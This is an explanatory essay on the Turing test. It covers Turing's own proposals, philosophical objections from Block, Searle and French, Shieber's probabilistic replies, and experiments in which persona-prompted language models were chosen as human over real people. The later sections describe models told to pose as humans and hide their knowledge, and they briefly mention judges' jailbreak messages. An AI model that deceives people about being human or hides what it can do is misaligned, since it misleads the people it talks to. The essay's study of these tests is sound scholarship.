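# The Turing test as a measure of language models: open conversation versus topic-bound tests with expert judges

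## How the Turing test works and what Turing proposed

The Turing test checks whether a machine can hold a typed conversation so much like a person's that a judge cannot tell the two apart. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* under the name "imitation game". He meant it to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. The judge (Turing wrote "interrogator") exchanges typed messages with hidden participants and decides which of them is human. For most of the test's history, no program did well at it. But in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) found that judges picked a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as the human more often than they picked the real person it was up against.

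The judges in that experiment were undergraduates and paid online participants who could chat about anything, and the human they compared with the machine was another participant. This is a general Turing test. A topic-bound test limits the conversation to a subject, community or person the judge knows well, and ideally uses expert judges, whose knowledge of the topic has been tested. A machine can pass the general test without showing much understanding of any subject, and the topic-bound test is an attempt to fix this. Both tests have roots in Turing's own writing, though most readers remember only the general one.

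### The game of 1950

Turing started with a game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of a judge (C), who knows them only as X and Y. The judge questions both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge choose wrongly. If the judge asks about hair, he might reply that his longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the judge, and Turing thought she would probably do best to tell the truth. She can add that she is the real woman, but this doesn't help, because the man can say the same. The players answer by teleprinter or through a go-between, so that the judge can't identify them by voice.

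In the second game, a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" in this game as in the first, so his criterion compares two error rates. Suppose judges pick the wrong person in 30 of every 100 man-woman games. A machine does well if judges also go wrong in about 30 of every 100 games against it. If men are poor impersonators and fool judges in only five of every 100 games, the machine needs to fool judges in only five of every 100 as well.

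Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges called the man-woman game a red herring, but the philosopher Jack Copeland, in the introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), answers that it is part of the procedure for scoring the test. The wording of Turing's criterion supports Copeland. Experimenters have mostly ignored the game. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), who ran it as a benchmark in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, correctly object that the 50% pass mark in recent experiments is not Turing's. Still, 50% has a clear meaning, that judges do no better than chance, and it is a stricter mark than Turing's whenever judges can tell men from women better than by guessing.

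Some commentators conclude from the setup that the machine has to impersonate a woman. Copeland thinks this is unlikely. Later in the same paper, Turing gives the part of B to a man, and in a 1952 broadcast he has the machine pretend to be a man. Modern experiments follow a looser reading, in which the machine can pretend to be any kind of person.

Turing did not offer the game as a definition of thinking. On his view, success would be good evidence of thinking, but he conceded that a machine might do something that deserves the name and still lose because its thinking was too unlike a man's. He pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would do just as badly, since his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. So a machine has to hide its strengths. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and after about 30 seconds gets the answer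 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing explains that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose.

### The five-minute prediction

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. Judges would therefore be wrong at least 30% of the time. These are the most quoted numbers in the paper.

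People have often mistaken this prediction for the pass mark. In 2014, at an event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, the organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test. Temtsin and colleagues point out that the announcement was based on the prediction. Other writers have reversed the figure, claiming Turing said that computers would deceive 70% of judges. Turing was predicting how far programmers would get by about the year 2000. The prediction involves no comparison with the man-woman game, and it does not make five minutes a rule, since Turing never fixed a length for the game.

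Turing also gave a much longer estimate. In a BBC radio discussion recorded in January 1952, the mathematician Max Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". Turing agreed and said it would take at least 100 years. The speakers were reading from prepared scripts, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot notes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, so this was probably not a slip of the tongue. The two forecasts are consistent if Turing thought that five minutes with an average judge was a far easier test than questioning without limits. He doesn't say this, but the numbers are hard to reconcile any other way unless he had changed his mind.

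### One hidden participant or two

Turing's 1950 game is a three-party test in which the judge talks with a machine and a human and must decide which is the human. In the two-party form, the judge talks with a single hidden participant and says whether it is human or machine. Turing described this form in the 1952 broadcast, with a jury instead of a single judge. The machine passes if it deceives a considerable proportion of the jurors. He wanted each jury to judge many times and sometimes to question a real man, because otherwise jurors could answer "machine" every time without thinking.

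Turing's worry was justified, but his remedy only partly addresses it. Suppose a suspicious judge says "machine" in 80% of conversations, whatever the answers are like. A machine will pass as human 20% of the time, which looks like failure, but real people will also pass only 20% of the time. A trusting judge could call both human 80% of the time. In either case, the machine's score mostly reflects how suspicious or trusting the judge is, so it means little unless it is compared with the humans' score.

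Jones and Bergen give two reasons for preferring a three-party test. The judge can compare the machine directly with a real person, whereas a judge in a two-party test can only compare it with a mental picture of how people write. The judge also knows that exactly one of the two participants is a machine, so even a suspicious judge has to name one of them as the human. Copeland gives evidence that judges who interview one participant at a time are biased towards judging participants to be machines. At the January 2000 round of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that then used this format, judges took humans for computers ten times and never took a computer for a human.

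The usual score for the three-party form is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50%, and a win rate of 40% means the judges were right 60% of the time. One weakness of this form is that the result depends on which human the machine is compared with. Someone who is bored or types three words at a time can lose to a machine that a livelier person would have beaten. The judge also has to divide the available time between two conversations.

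### Chess and the sonnet

Turing's first version of the test used chess rather than conversation. *Intelligent Machinery* (Turing, 1948), a report, ends with an experiment involving a "paper machine", a set of written rules for playing chess that a person works through by hand. One man operates the rules. Two others, both "rather poor" players, sit in separate rooms, and one of them plays a game without knowing whether the moves come from the other player or from the rules. Turing thought this player might find it quite hard to tell, and added that he had carried out an experiment of roughly this kind.

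Turing's chess test is limited to one topic, and its result depends heavily on how much the judge knows about that topic. Just before describing the test, Turing remarked that whether we see intelligence in a thing depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He noted that one person may consider it intelligent while another, who has worked out the rules of its behaviour, does not. A strong chess player might have worked out the paper machine's rules quickly.

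Turing seems to have moved from chess to open conversation because of his critics. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025), he was content with chess as a first trial until 1949, when the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi pressed him. They were unimpressed by a game with fixed rules and wanted to see mastery of language. Jefferson had said in a lecture that he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it felt.

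Turing replied to Jefferson that the game, without player B, is already in common use as the viva voce, an oral exam that shows whether someone really understands a thing or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his invented example, an examiner questions a poet whose sonnet opens with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the poet answers that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the poet objects that nobody would welcome the comparison. The examiner gets the poet to agree that Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character, is in a way a reminder of Christmas, then points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The poet replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

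The examiner changes one thing at a time and builds each question on the previous answer. A candidate who had memorised a commentary might be able to answer the question about metre. It would be much harder to prepare a reply to the question about Mr Pickwick, because that question arises only from what the candidate has just said. To ask these questions, the examiner has to know how metre works, what winter suggests and who Mr Pickwick is. The examiner also reaches a different kind of verdict, judging whether the candidate understands the poem rather than whether the candidate is human.

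The exchange is an invented illustration, not evidence that such exams work on machines. It has also been in print for decades, so it is very likely in the training data of language models. Turing returned to the idea in a 1951 radio talk, where he again described a machine whose answers people could hardly tell from a man's. He said he was imagining "something like a viva-voce examination", with everything typed. The rules of the 1950 game allow a judge to question this way but don't require it. Turing thought that question and answer could bring in almost any field of human endeavour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett later defended this freedom as the source of the test's power.

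### Jurors who are not expert about machines

In the 1952 broadcast, Turing said that the jurors "should not be expert about machines". This condition excludes only experts on machines, so a scholar of Elizabethan poetry who doesn't know how chatbots tend to write would meet it.

Gonçalves suggests two reasons for the rule. People who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour are inclined to explain its intelligence away, as the 1948 report already implied. Turing also wanted success to mark a change in what the general public thought about machines, which a panel of specialists could not show. Neither reason rules out a judge who knows the topic. Copeland reads the rule more broadly and would also exclude experts on minds. He has in mind objections like Robert French's, who proposed to identify the machine by timing how quickly each participant recognises a word after seeing a related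 one. French's method also depends on knowing how to identify a machine, which is different from knowing a topic such as sonnets.

The chess experiment, with its "rather poor" judge, is the only passage in Turing's texts that offers evidence against using topic experts. Turing didn't say why he wanted weak players. Perhaps he wanted them only because the paper machine was a modest player and a strong opponent would have exposed it. Overall, his texts allow expert judges but don't require them, and his best example of a searching conversation depends on an expert judge.

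### Language models and persona prompts

The machines in today's tests are language models, which are programs trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Developers then train them further on feedback so that they give good replies. In conversation, a model generates its replies from a prompt, which is a set of written instructions, and everything the two sides have typed so far, without using answers written in advance.

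Jones and Bergen gave their models two kinds of prompt. The short one told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and added some practical information such as recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to pretend to be an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The same models did worse without the persona, so a test result applies to a model together with its prompt.

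On balance, Turing's rules seem to allow a persona. In 1952 he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", including pauses and spelling mistakes, and the deliberate arithmetic errors he described in 1950 are tricks too. Gonçalves, however, argues that Turing meant to exclude any machine engineered specifically to pass, and cites a talk of about 1951 in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it grew into a form fixed beforehand.

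It does make the judge's work harder, as one of Turing's own examples shows. When the judge asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the player declines, saying "I never could write poetry". In an open conversation that is a natural human reply, and a slangy introvert can give it on nearly any subject, but it would fail an oral exam on poetry.

### The choices every test has to make

Turing left much unspecified, so anyone who runs a test has to make six decisions. One is how much the judge should know about the topic and, separately, about how language models typically behave. Another is who the comparison human should be. Turing's player B wanted the judge to identify the players correctly, but a paid participant may not care much. On a specialist topic, almost any machine will also look knowledgeable next to a participant who knows nothing about it.

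The topic may be open or fixed. Judges may make up questions as the conversation goes along, or every participant may answer the same list. A shared list makes answers easier to compare but rules out the follow-up questions that the sonnet exam depends on. Time limits also matter. Temtsin and colleagues let each game run until the judge was ready to decide, partly because a machine can use up a fixed amount of time with long replies.

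Finally, the tests differ in how they are scored. A win rate of 50% means that judges could not tell the machine from the particular people it was compared with. Turing's criterion is whether the machine deceives judges as often as a man posing as a woman does. An examiner's mark measures how well the candidate knew the subject, so a machine could earn a high mark even if every judge knew it was a machine.

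## Arguments about what a passed conversation proves

When judges can't tell a machine from a person, the machine may seem to understand what it was talking about. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber sets out the argument for its intelligence as a syllogism: if a machine passes the test, it gives sensible replies to what the judge types; anything that gives sensible replies is intelligent; therefore a machine that passes is intelligent.

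A judge sees perhaps a dozen replies, but passing is plausible evidence of intelligence or understanding only if the machine would also have replied sensibly to questions the judge didn't ask. The argument therefore needs two steps. It first infers a general ability to converse from the judge's failure to spot the machine, then infers intelligence or understanding from that ability. Anyone who wants to conclude that a model understands immunology must also show that the ability extends to immunology. Philosophers have argued most about the second step, but for language models the first is already a problem.

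### What a judge's failure shows

Whether two things are indistinguishable depends on who is trying to distinguish them. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) defines this mathematically. A machine imitating a target passes against a particular judge if that judge identifies the hidden participant correctly with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small margin above guessing. The same imitation may fail with another judge. A definition could leave out the judge by requiring the machine's replies to match the target's in every possible context, but nobody could check this because there may be infinitely many.

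The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), worried about judges who are too easy to fool. His example is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. The program searches for key words, so if someone mentions their father, it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of him. If it finds no key word, it may return to an earlier sentence that contained "my". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block thought that a more complex but equally mindless program might fool almost any judge, and that whether a machine thinks can't depend on how gullible people are. He also recognized that a judge might wrongly reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style.

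The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made a related complaint in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, a 1995 conference paper. Turing's rules don't specify how skilled the judge must be, yet the result depends heavily on that skill, so a pass may only reflect the judge's lack of it. Any experiment that succeeds when someone fails to find a difference has this weakness, because careless people often miss differences.

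Gonçalves replies that Hayes and Ford misread Turing by treating a thought experiment as the design for a practical one. On his reading, Turing deliberately kept changing the conditions of the game to illustrate that a digital computer could imitate any chosen type of person. Gonçalves may well be right about what Turing meant in 1950, but Hayes and Ford's objection still applies to later experiments that used real judges and reported a win rate. The remedy for those experiments is to find better judges or get them to ask better questions.

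### How much a few questions can reveal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a good judge would need very few questions. In *Can Machines Think?* (1985), he attributes to Turing a "quick-probe assumption" that nothing could win the imitation game without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. One of Dennett's examples comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. If a committee refuses a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence, "they" means the group, but changing "advocated" to "feared" makes it mean the committee. Grammar alone doesn't tell a reader which is meant, so the reader has to know something about committees, parades and politics. A judge can test for that knowledge by asking who "they" were.

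Dennett compares the imitation game to a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a day picked at random, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French dish of pike dumplings for lunch. None of this makes a city great, but a city that offers all of it almost certainly offers a great deal else. Such a quick test only works if nobody has prepared for it specifically. Dennett noted that a small town that wanted to pass could hire some musicians, a few athletes and a cook, and rent a cheap Rembrandt.

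Oscar Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, a post to an early AI mailing list, reports Dennett's conclusions that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used" and that weakened versions of it are everywhere. Using the test well requires the judge to ask hard questions, but in experiments with open conversation most judges prefer small talk. Dennett also thought it unlikely that any computer would ever pass. Now that models have passed the general test, a defender of the quick probe can say either that they have the vast competence Dennett had in mind or that the judges didn't probe. The win rate alone can't show which explanation is right. Testing models with Winograd's sentence wouldn't settle the question either, because the sentence has been in print since 1972 and is very likely in the training data.

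Shieber describes the probe mathematically. If someone throws 100 darts at random at a black dartboard with a red region of unknown size, and 75 land in the red, they can be fairly sure that red covers more than half the board. The board stands for all possible conversations, and the red region for those in which the machine replies sensibly. Suppose a machine counts as having a general ability if it would reply sensibly in at least half of them. A machine below that level could still reply sensibly in 75% of k randomly chosen conversations by luck, but the probability of this is at most about e^(−k/16), or roughly 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

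The formula assumes that questions are drawn at random from all possible topics. If a thousand judges all ask about the weekend, their verdicts are strong evidence only that the machine can talk about weekends. Shieber describes an extreme case, the rigged demonstration, in which the judge sticks to subjects she knows the machine handles well. The transcript may impress outsiders, but it provides no information about the machine's general ability. Shieber also notes that a judge who designs each new test in the light of earlier ones can, in theory, make far fewer errors than one who chooses questions at random. The examiner in Turing's sonnet dialogue works in much this way.

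### Block's machine

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine must be intelligent if it replies sensibly to questioning as hard as Dennett wants. Dennett, in *Turing's Brainchild*, a later introduction to Turing's paper, calls the test "just scientific" because whatever thinking is, it ought to have effects that people can observe. Shieber explains the disagreement by comparing a cold with fluency in Italian. A schoolboy can fake a cold because coughing is only a symptom of a hidden cause, but nobody can fake an hour of perfect Italian, because speaking it that way is all there is to being fluent. Defenders of the test think intelligence is like fluency in Italian. Block thinks it is more like a cold, and he devised a hypothetical machine to support this view.

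Block imagines a team of programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one side makes sense throughout. The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write them all as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the judge answers, the machine does the same with the three sentences so far and types out a fourth. It always has a sensible reply, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers came up with anything clever it says, such as a pun, beforehand.

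Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. The process needn't be human. He would count Martians as intelligent if they traded and exchanged films with us, even if their psychology worked quite differently from ours. But he rules out a machine that only looks up its replies, which he compares to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. Block admits he can't say exactly how rich the processing must be for intelligence, but he doesn't think he needs to, since one can reject a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without having a better one.

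The obvious objection to Block's machine is that it would be too large to build. Block assumes that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one possible counterexample is enough to defeat such a claim.

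### Shieber's answer

Shieber accepts the logical point and asks whether any machine that fits inside the universe could pass in this way. English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word, so the table has to cover about 2^(5n) likely sequences of n words. That means about a thousand sequences of two words, a million of four and a trillion of eight. Shieber puts the storage capacity of the whole accessible universe at 10^200 bits, a deliberately inflated figure. A table of that size could cover only about 140 words of conversation, or less than a minute of speech. Even if he has underestimated that capacity by a thousand orders of magnitude, the table could cover only about 800 words.

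In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also accounts for the time signals take to travel from the store to the judge, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. For a store with a one-mile radius and a terabit in every cubic centimetre, he calculates a limit of 5.6 seconds, or around 19 words.

Block anticipated that someone might appeal to size by redefining intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. He answered that this concedes his point because it adds a condition on the machine's internal process. Shieber accepts the condition but argues that a judge can check it from outside. A machine that keeps replying sensibly beyond the limit can't be using a table, so the judge has learned something about its process from the conversation.

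This seems right within its limits, and Shieber acknowledges that some other objection to the test might still succeed. Block also sketched other unintelligent machines, including a robot that needs no enormous table because it works out what a person would say from a complete theory of that person's psychology. But the robot's lack of intelligence is much less obvious than the table's, and Block later told Shieber that the passage went too far.

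The limit also depends on how unpredictable the judge is. English averages five bits per word, but "Hi, how are you?" carries far less because so many people type it, and a small table could cover most greetings. Fixing the topic also lowers the average, which counts against topic-bound tests and is part of what Shieber disliked about the Loebner contest. But the effect is limited. Suppose, for illustration, that questions about immunology carry two bits per word instead of five. The store with the one-mile radius would then last for 47 words instead of 19, and an immunologist could exceed that in two or three questions.

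### Neither a table nor free of memorised text

A language model works differently from Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a list. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each taking up 16 bits, has about 2^44 bits of storage. If it used all of them as a table of replies, then by Shieber's estimate it would run out after about nine words. Models can keep up a conversation for thousands of words, so they must be working out their replies from something much more compact than a list. Programmers also didn't think of the replies in advance. Block himself says that if engineers equip a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it exhibits is its own.

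But models have memorised a lot of text, most of it written by people. A model that explains how vaccines work in the same terms as every textbook may be doing something close to copying a grandmaster's moves, though copying can't fully explain how it correctly predicts the result of an experiment that nobody has described. Shieber's limit rules out a machine that only looks things up, but not one that recalls stock answers to common questions and handles other questions badly. A judge can't detect that kind of machine by asking only common questions.

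Block also suggested a hybrid machine with a relatively small store of conversations and ELIZA's tricks. People misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only has to do as well as most people may need far less than the full list of conversations. Modern models can do much more than this hybrid could, but the general Turing test gives them little chance to show it, particularly when the model plays someone who has no reason to know much.

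Gonçalves thinks critics underrate what a pass has taught us. He credits it with showing that models generalise better once they exceed certain thresholds of data and computing power, and that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. He asks who would have said beforehand that using language requires no intelligence, and warns of the "AI effect", the habit of deciding, once a machine can do a task, that the task never needed intelligence. This is a fair challenge to anyone who dismisses fluency altogether. But fluency doesn't imply knowledge of a particular subject, since most people who speak perfect English know very little immunology.

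John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, applies to any program, however it works. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. He understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program can't by itself produce understanding. Many critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and still understand nothing. Shieber dismisses the argument as resting on faith that nothing that merely manipulates symbols could be intelligent. Whoever is right, the argument applies equally to a model that gets through small talk and one that satisfies a panel of immunologists, so it gives no reason to prefer one test over the other.

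### Intelligent or merely human

While Block and Searle describe machines that pass without deserving to, Robert French was more concerned with intelligent machines that fail. His 1990 paper, *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, describes an imaginary island where the only flying things anyone has seen are seagulls. The islanders decide that an object can fly if observers with radar can't tell it from a seagull, so helicopters and bats fail the test. French argues that the Turing test has the same defect, because it detects only human intelligence shaped by a particular culture.

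French's evidence is a type of question that draws on associations people have never consciously examined. For example, people might rate "Flugly" from 0 to 10 as a name for a child's teddy bear, and then as the surname of a glamorous film star. People who grew up speaking English tend to give similar answers, though they would struggle to explain them. French thought a machine could match those answers only if it had experienced the world as people do. Language models weaken that claim, since many such associations are reflected in text and a model can learn them there without that experience.

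French's main point still holds. A judge who catches a machine with the teddy bear question has found that it lacks a human background, but the machine might still be brilliant at immunology. Shieber agrees that failing the test doesn't show a lack of intelligence, and he defends only the inference from passing. Topic-bound tests can have the same problem. An immunologist who asks what the lab smelled like on the first day of a doctorate is asking about personal history, and may identify a machine whose immunology is faultless.

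Hayes and Ford object that the test rewards machines for imitating human faults. An engineer who wanted to win would have to build in slow replies and deliberate errors, like the wrong sum in Turing's example, which make a machine less useful and no more intelligent. Hayes and Ford also call the test species-biased and circular, on the grounds that human conversational competence is defined only as passing it.

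Gonçalves answers that the turn to human language was a concession to Turing's critics, and that such concessions belong in a good thought experiment. Turing expected the faults to appear naturally in a machine that learned from teaching, "without special 'coaching'". This defends Turing better than it defends recent experiments, because a persona prompt that tells a model to use slang is surely special coaching.

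In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Alexandre Kabbach (2025) argues that Turing was interested in normal intelligence, the kind most people have, which includes making mistakes. For example, hardly anyone spells perfectly, so a machine that does stands out. Adding random errors won't help, because people make particular kinds of errors. Kabbach thinks models such as ChatGPT are unlikely to pass because they are built for correct and exceptional performance, which he calls "artificial smartness". Developers could in principle train the same models to make normal mistakes, he says, but he expects this to be a serious scientific challenge.

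Jones and Bergen needed only a persona prompt to get models to pass, with no special training on human errors. Kabbach's distinction still fits their results quite well, since the models did worse without the persona. He also points out that the game distorts how the human participants behave. People who know a judge is assessing them may act as they think a normal person should, which isn't quite how they normally act.

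If Kabbach is right about what the test targets, it is a poor way to detect specialist knowledge. Asked how T cells tell the body's own tissue from an infection, a normal person might say they dropped biology at sixteen, and a model could lose by giving a full and accurate answer. The general test therefore gives a model an incentive to hide specialist knowledge.

### A hypothetical calculation

Probabilities make it easier to see how much a pass should count. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a certain model knows immunology, meaning that it would answer an immunologist's questions well, including new ones. In a casual chat the model passes as human with a probability of 0.70 if it knows immunology and 0.65 if it doesn't. Knowing the subject helps only slightly, because the subject hardly ever comes up. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it knows immunology:

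0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.65) = 0.52

Now suppose an immunologist asks the questions. A model that knows the subject passes with a probability of 0.60, a little lower than before, because an expert may also identify it by its style or the biography it gives. A model that doesn't know the subject passes with a probability of 0.05. The same calculation now gives 0.92. All of these inputs are invented.

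| Conversation | Chance of a pass if the model knows immunology | Chance of a pass if it doesn't | Chance that it knows immunology after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 0.70 | 0.65 | 52% | 46% |
| Immunologist's questions | 0.60 | 0.05 | 92% | 30% |

The model is more likely to pass the casual chat than the immunologist's questions, whether or not it knows immunology, but passing the chat is almost worthless as evidence of that knowledge. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely a pass is if the model knows immunology than if it doesn't. That ratio is about 1.08 for the casual chat and 12 for the immunologist's questions. It would take 34 independent casual passes in a row to provide as much evidence as one pass with the immunologist. If all 34 judges ask about the weekend, the chats aren't independent and provide far less evidence.

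An expert judge doesn't guarantee a high ratio, because a model might pass on memorised answers if the immunologist asks only textbook questions. If the 0.05 is raised to 0.40 to allow for this, a pass lifts the chance to only 60%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who first gave the model a 10% chance of knowing immunology should raise that to 57% after a pass on the original, harder questions.

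The calculation treats knowing immunology as the ability to answer further questions well and does not include understanding. A follower of Searle could accept the 92% and still deny that the model understands any immunology, whatever questions the test included.

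## Experiments with ordinary judges and open conversation

The casual chat in that calculation was invented, but real experiments with ordinary judges look a lot like it. Their results differ widely. In San Diego, judges picked a language model with a persona prompt as the human over the real person in almost three games out of four. In Christchurch, New Zealand, judges correctly picked the person over another model in 36 games out of 37.

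### Two-party games

"Human or Not?", an online game from 2023, was by far the most popular experiment of this kind, with about 1.5 million players. According to Temtsin and colleagues, each player chatted with a hidden partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a chatbot. Players identified the chatbots, which all ran on language models, 60% of the time.

The game is weak evidence despite its size. Two minutes is only enough for a few short lines, and the partner was also trying to work out whether the player was human. Some people pretended to be chatbots to mislead their partners, whereas Turing's player B is supposed to help the judge. Once judges know this happens, a robotic answer is no longer good evidence that they are talking to a machine.

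Jones, Bergen and two colleagues extended the two-party game to five minutes and gave the model a character to play. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that judges in these earlier games took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and the later GPT-4o 77% of the time. Temtsin and colleagues quote the prompt, which described the character as "young and kind of sassy", not very knowledgeable and "pretty bad at math". They compare this character with Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old from Ukraine, and suspect that judges made allowances for both. Like ELIZA's psychiatrist in the 1960s, these characters never have to show that they know anything, though the psychiatrist had the best excuse, because a psychiatrist can answer almost any question with another question.

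### The three-party games in San Diego

Jones and Bergen released their first three-party results as a preprint in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published them in May 2026 together with a longer experiment. The judges in the first two experiments were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who earned course credit, and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the comparison human.

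The judge saw both conversations on a split screen and sent the first message in each. Nobody could send two messages in a row or write more than 300 characters at a time. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that the judge couldn't identify it by its speed. After five minutes, or sooner if ready, the judge said which participant they thought was human and why.

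The analysis covers 1,023 games. The median conversation had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes, so a typical judge asked each participant only about four questions. Turing's imaginary examiner also takes only four questions to get from the metre of a sonnet to Mr Pickwick, so four questions can go fairly deep if each one builds on the last answer.

The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Jones and Bergen chose them, along with the persona prompt, after trying seven models and five prompts. They also tested GPT-4o, without a persona, and a version of ELIZA. The table gives the win rates, including those from the later 15-minute games.

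| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Paid online participants, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Paid online participants, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
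| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

A win rate near 50% could mean that the machine is a good imitator or that the judges are clicking at random. ELIZA was included as a positive control, a comparison that judges ought to get right if they can detect a difference. In the five-minute games, they chose the real person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so they can't all have been guessing. But ELIZA is an easy opponent, and judges who can spot it may still miss a subtler difference, so a win rate near 50% against another machine doesn't prove that there is no difference to find.

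GPT-4.5's result with the persona is more convincing because it is so far above 50%. The judges noticed some difference between the model and the real person but drew the wrong conclusion from it, since reversing all their verdicts would have given the right answer 73% of the time.

For the 15-minute games, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 more people through Prolific and didn't let them stop early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona prompt. The median conversation grew to 22 messages, but judges still couldn't pick out the human. They chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, which is on the edge of being significantly above chance, and Llama 56% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. The judges got better at spotting ELIZA, which suggests they made some use of the extra time.

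### How the persona wins

Most judges mainly made small talk. They asked about daily activities or personal details in 61% of the five-minute games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. A game could fall into several categories. In 19%, they asked whether the other party was human. Only 12% of games included a question that tested knowledge or reasoning, even counting questions about the news.

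The judges' reasons followed the same pattern. Judges most often mentioned style, such as a typo or a more human choice of words (27% of reasons), followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Many wrote only that they had a feeling.

The persona suits judges like these very well. The character is 19 years old, writes very short replies and, according to the prompt Jones and Bergen published with the preprint, lacks "expansive world knowledge". Short replies give a judge little to examine, and slang and loose punctuation look human. If a judge asks something difficult, the model can say it has no idea, and the comparison human, who wasn't chosen for any particular knowledge, may well say the same. If both do, the judge still has two plausible humans and has learned nothing about what the model knows.

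A model can lose the game by showing knowledge. One judge recognised a human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Reasons of this kind were among the most accurate that judges gave, so the models as a group weren't hiding their knowledge perfectly. However, that accuracy includes games with models that had no persona and no instructions to hide what they knew.

Bergen gives a similar explanation in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models won by making mistakes like a person's rather than by showing knowledge. Bergen adds that they may be able to seem human without being able to work out what that requires. GPT-4.5's results support this, since it lost nearly two games in three when its prompt gave it the goal but no persona. The same judges met models with and without the persona, in random order, so the rise in GPT-4.5's win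 rate from 36% without it to 73% with it is good evidence that the extra instructions made the model more convincing.

Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions, such as one telling it to ignore everything it has been told before. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Asking about the weather or about human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a huge amount of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily imitate such answers. Judges who think a machine can fake anything but feelings will therefore tend to ask ineffective questions.

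### Students judging students

The undergraduates were better than the online participants at telling every machine from a human. Jones and Bergen suggest this may be because the students shared a campus with the comparison humans and could ask about local lunch spots or the latest slang. If so, the result would be an early sign that a test tied to a community is harder for a machine.

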